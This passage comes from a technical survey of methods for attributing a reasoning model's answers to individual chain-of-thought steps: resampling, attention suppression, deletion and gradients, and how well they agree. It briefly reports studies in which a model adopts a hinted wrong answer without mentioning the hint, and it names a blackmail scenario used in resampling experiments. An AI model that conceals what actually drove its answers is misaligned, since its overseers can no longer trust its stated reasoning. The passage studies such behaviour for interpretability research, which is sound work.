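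Training a model to forget a step connects the written step to what the model has stored in its weights, which deleting text can't do. It doesn't establish that the model read the written sentence, since the model may have used the same knowledge to reach the answer without reading it. The method also suits facts better than decisions. Training a model to forget sentence 13 might make it worse at converting numbers in general, and the analyst would then learn little about why it chose to convert this one. The analyst also needs to test the model on unrelated questions to see whether the training removed only the intended content.

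### Gradients through sampled text

None of these methods traces a component's influence through the text the model goes on to write, because sampling blocks ordinary gradients. One proposal would find circuits using the policy gradient, the standard way around this problem in reinforcement learning. It would measure how a component changes the probability of each possible text instead of how it changes one fixed text.

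The proposal gives each component a dial z. At 1 the component works normally, and at 0 it takes the value it would have on an altered input. Let F be a score for the finished text, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of turning the dial on the average score is

d/dz E[F] = E[ F × Σ d/dz ln p(xₜ) ],

where E is the average over sampled traces, the sum runs over all tokens, and p(xₜ) is the probability of token t given the text before it. Nothing on the right requires a gradient through the random draw. The analyst samples many traces, calculates ordinary gradients of the token probabilities, and gives more weight to traces with higher scores. Repeating this at several dial settings between 0 and 1 and averaging the results gives the component's attribution. One set of traces per setting covers every component at once.

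The estimate is noisy. Suppose the model's answer is right if it converts to decimal and wrong otherwise, and it converts with probability 0.3. If turning up a component's dial raises that probability at a rate of 0.2, a single trace gives an estimate of 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 when the model converts and 0 when it doesn't. These estimates average 0.2, the true effect, but their standard deviation is 0.31. Averaging about 240 traces would reduce the standard error to 0.02, a tenth of the effect.

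In a real trace, every token adds a noisy term to the sum, including the thousands that have nothing to do with the choice. If the terms are about equally noisy, the number of traces needed grows roughly in proportion to their length. A small change early in a trace can also greatly change the rest, which makes a gradient a poor guide to the effects of larger interventions. The proposal did not include an implementation, so nobody has shown that it works on a reasoning model. Resampling with one component switched on and off may be more reliable, but it has to be repeated for each component.

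Selecting steps first could make the policy gradient more practical. An analyst interested in sentence 13 could begin every sample just before it, stop at the end of the sentence, and set F to 1 if the model proposes converting to decimal. Each sample would contain about 30 tokens instead of thousands, so the gradient would take less compute to estimate and be much less noisy. The analyst would still need to test the highest-scoring components by switching them off and resampling.

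## When does a short list of steps misrepresent the reasoning?

An analyst who studies only a few selected steps assumes that a few steps have most of the influence and that another method would have selected roughly the same ones, but either assumption can be false.

### How well the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues scored the same 20 traces using receiver heads, attention suppression (hiding a sentence from all later tokens) and resampling. They compared the scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

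| Methods compared | What they rank | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | Sentences | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | Sentences | .19 | .10 to .28 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The resampling scores in this table measure effects on later sentences. Sentence 13 stood out in the trace about 66666 because of its effect on the final answer, and Bogdan and colleagues don't report such a correlation for that kind of effect.

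The agreement is consistent but weak. Receiver-head and resampling scores correlated positively in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression and resampling scores in 19. But if two measures have a correlation of .22 and their scores follow a bell curve, their lists of the ten highest-scoring sentences out of 144 would share about 1.4 sentences on average. Two random lists would share 0.7.

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things. Resampling includes the effects a sentence has by changing what the model writes next, while suppression holds the text fixed. Resampling scores also contain random noise, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Attention scores for a fixed text involve no sampling, so for receiver heads and resampling,

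measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of resampling scores for the same trace. With a reliability of 0.5, a measured .22 would correspond to a true correlation of .31. For the true correlation to be .8, the reliability would have to be about 0.08, and the resampling scores would then be nearly useless by themselves. An analyst can estimate the reliability by splitting the rollouts into two halves and comparing the scores.

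A less favorable reading is that the two methods' scores correlate mainly because of distance. If both methods give high scores to neighboring sentences, their scores will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. The higher correlation for nearby pairs fits the authors' explanation, that resampling captures mostly direct effects at short range, but it also fits this reading, since influence tends to fall most steeply over the first few steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* offers a way to separate the two explanations because it calculates the average absolute score of all pairs d steps apart. Subtracting that average from each pair's score, for both methods, would leave only the agreement that distance can't explain.

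### Do suppression scores follow the argument?

Lee and colleagues compared suppression scores with their ReasoningFlow graphs, in which an edge links a step to an earlier one that a reader needs to judge it. They calculated the scores for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. High scores predicted edges better than chance, but in all four combinations of model and task, they did no better than a rule that links each step to the K steps just before it.

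Any score that favors recent steps will beat random guessing, because fewer than one in a hundred pairs of nodes is connected by an edge. QwQ's graphs for the mathematics problems have 456 nodes on average, which makes about 104,000 possible pairs, but a typical node has only one or two incoming edges.

Annotation errors could explain why the suppression scores failed to beat the nearest-steps rule, since the language model that drew the edges often disagreed with human annotators. To check, Lee and colleagues inspected 30 pairs of steps that had no edge in the graph but were in the top 0.01% of suppression scores. Seven were annotation errors. In the other 23, the steps were unrelated or connected only through other steps. Random annotation errors would also make the nearest-steps rule perform worse, so they can't easily explain the result.

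However, the errors may be systematic. The annotation prompt included guidance that the source of a step is usually close to it, with exceptions such as restatements. If the model applied this guidance too broadly, it would miss distant links, and the nearest-steps rule would look better than it is.

Not all of the 23 remaining pairs count against suppression either. A step can get a high score because it affects a later step indirectly, through another step. It can also change how the model phrases a later step without being a premise for it, as the remark "let me break this down step by step" did in Levy and colleagues' example.

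The scores are also open to doubt. Lee and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the KL divergences, as *Thought Anchors* did, so a large change at a single token has little effect on them. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhong and others, who trained probes on synthetic logic problems and recovered the true dependencies from differences between activations. Activations can therefore contain this information even if suppression doesn't recover it.

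Both the scores and the annotations probably contribute to the mismatch. Either way, an analyst shouldn't treat a map of suppression scores as a map of the argument. A fairer test would use only pairs at least ten steps apart, where picking the nearest steps doesn't help, and have people check the edges.

### Decisive plans that deletion removes

Resampling and deletion seem to give different results for plans. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled steps, plans and expressions of uncertainty such as backtracking mattered most, while Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted the steps in their deletion cores by function. To detect effects too small to change the answer, they also measured how much intervening on one step shifted the activations of later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally caused larger shifts than paraphrasing it, but no type of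 step stood out.

The disagreement is partly because the two tests measure different things. In an invented example, a trace has three steps: a plan to convert hexadecimal 66666 to decimal, the result 419,430, and the observation that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The model answers correctly 95% of the time after reading all three.

| Step | Correct if the model writes a different step and continues | Correct if the analyst deletes the step and keeps the rest |
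|---|---|---|
| Plan to convert | 30% | 95% |
| Result, 419,430 | 93% | 20% |
| Comparison with powers of 2 | 94% | 85% |

Without the plan, the model usually multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, so the plan is decisive under resampling. It can still be deleted, because the remaining text already contains the converted number, 419,430. Resampling the step that states this number changes little, because a model that has just written the plan will nearly always reach it by some route. Deleting the number matters much more, because the model can rarely answer correctly without it if it has to answer at once.

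*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar split. A strong model evaluates a Boolean expression, which combines true and false values, and reaches the right answer no matter which step an analyst resamples from. A step that evaluates part of the expression therefore has zero advantage, meaning it doesn't raise the model's expected accuracy. Yet the step is logically necessary, because a different result there could have led to a wrong answer.

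These examples explain why the two methods produce different lists, but not why Nikankin and colleagues found no pattern. If the examples were typical, the cores would contain many calculations and few plans. Duplicate steps may obscure the pattern, and some calculations can also be removed because the model can redo them while it answers.

The two groups also used different traces. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solved only some of the time, while Nikankin and colleagues analyzed only correct traces, from hundreds of problems. Neither group ran both tests on the same traces. Doing so with one set of step labels would show how much of the conflict is real.

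The finding about plans also depends on how the resampling is done. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that every kind of sentence had about the same importance until they excluded rollouts in which the removed content reappeared.

### When influence has no turning point

Any short list of steps would mislead in the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

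A hint can affect the answer directly, because the model can attend to it at any point, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes. To isolate the indirect effect, Macar and colleagues moved the first i sentences of each trace to a prompt that had the same question but no hint. They let the model continue 100 times from there and estimated

g(i) = P(hinted answer | question without the hint, first i sentences).

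They repeated this for every sentence in the trace. In most traces, g rose gradually as the transplanted part got longer. If a single biased sentence were responsible, g would have jumped at that sentence. If the hint had led to obviously bad reasoning, the model would have backtracked once the hint was gone, and g would have stayed low.

Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where, in their view, a hint slightly biases many separate choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. One sign of this is that "Wait" appears less often in the hinted traces. They add that such hints usually don't change the answer, which also suggests that their influence is weak.

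The design limits these conclusions in two ways. First, all 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, and the probability of a trace's final answer has to rise at some point, with or without a hint. To show how much of the rise the hint caused, the researchers would need to compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. Second, an average over 40 traces would look smooth even if each trace jumped suddenly at a different sentence. The evidence against turning points therefore has to come from the individual curves, and the paper plots only ten of them.

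If the influence is this gradual, ranking the sentences will not work. Suppose 60 sentences each raise the share of rollouts that give the hinted answer by one percentage point, from 20% to 80% overall. With 100 rollouts before each sentence and 100 after it, the standard error of a single effect is 6 to 7 points, so the ranking is almost entirely noise. The top sentence would still seem to have an effect of around 16 points, because its estimate is the largest of 60 noisy ones. Distinguishing its true effect from zero would take about 20,000 rollouts at each position. Even a perfect ranking would be of little use, since the top five sentences account for only 5 of the 60 points.

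The total effect is much easier to measure. With 100 rollouts at each end of the trace, the rise of 60 points has a margin of error of about 11 points. The analyst should therefore report the whole curve and the smallest number of sentences that account for half of the rise. That number is 30 in this example and would be 1 in a trace with one large jump. To avoid mistaking noise for a concentrated effect, the analyst should choose the sentences using half of the rollouts and measure their effects with the other half.

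Comparing many traces can also reveal a gradual influence. For example, it can show that the model writes "Wait" less often, even if no sentence in any one trace explains the answer.

### Checks for a list of steps

The most basic check is to compare the selected steps with randomly chosen ones. Nikankin and colleagues tried three gradient formulas for ranking steps on MATH-500. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the resulting cores averaged 27.8%, 29.2% and 26.1% of the sufficient prefix. Deleting steps in random order gave 30.0%, so the similar sizes of the three cores are not good evidence that gradients find the right steps. They compared the cores only by size, so the cores could contain different steps.

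The random steps should match the selected ones in position and length, because both can affect the scores. For each selected sentence, the analyst can use the nearest unselected sentence of similar length. Macar and colleagues ran a simpler control when they inserted sentences into the blackmail traces. Inserting them at random positions had similar effects to inserting them at the five positions ranked most important, so the ranking seems to have made little difference to that result.

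A second method helps most when its errors have different causes from the first method's. Receiver heads and suppression both use a fixed text, so resampling is a better check on either one than the other is. The analyst can resample only some of the sentences, for example ten selected by attention and ten matched ones, with 100 rollouts before and after each. For an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, this takes about 8.4 million tokens, compared with 30 million for all the sentences. If the selected sentences don't score clearly higher than the matched ones, attention is a poor guide to that trace.

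The analyst should also test the selected steps together, since tests of single steps miss duplicates. One way is to force answers from the selected steps alone, then from all the other steps without them:

| Selected steps give the answer | Other steps give the answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The list contains information that the rest lacks |
| Yes | Yes | The trace contains the information more than once, and other lists would work too |
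| No | Yes | The list misses what the model needs to answer |
| No | No | The model needs steps from both groups |

A randomly chosen set of the same length should go through the same test. The test only suits lists meant to contain the information behind the answer. A list of turning points would often fail it, because a plan alone doesn't contain the result. For such a list, the analyst can resample until all the selected content is gone, discard any rollout where some of it reappears, and see how much the outcomes change.

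A list can also change with the outcome the analyst measures. In the Boolean example, every step scores zero because the final answer never varies, but a step could still change how the model reaches that answer. Bogdan and colleagues found such an effect in the trace about the numbers printed in a book. When the trace included a plan to check the hundreds place again, the probability that the model would go on to the tens place rose by 0.43.

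Such checks are common. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace and 6.1 of a final answer. An analyst who wants to know how a model catches its errors could measure whether the model rechecks a result or corrects a step, and should state which outcome the list is based on.
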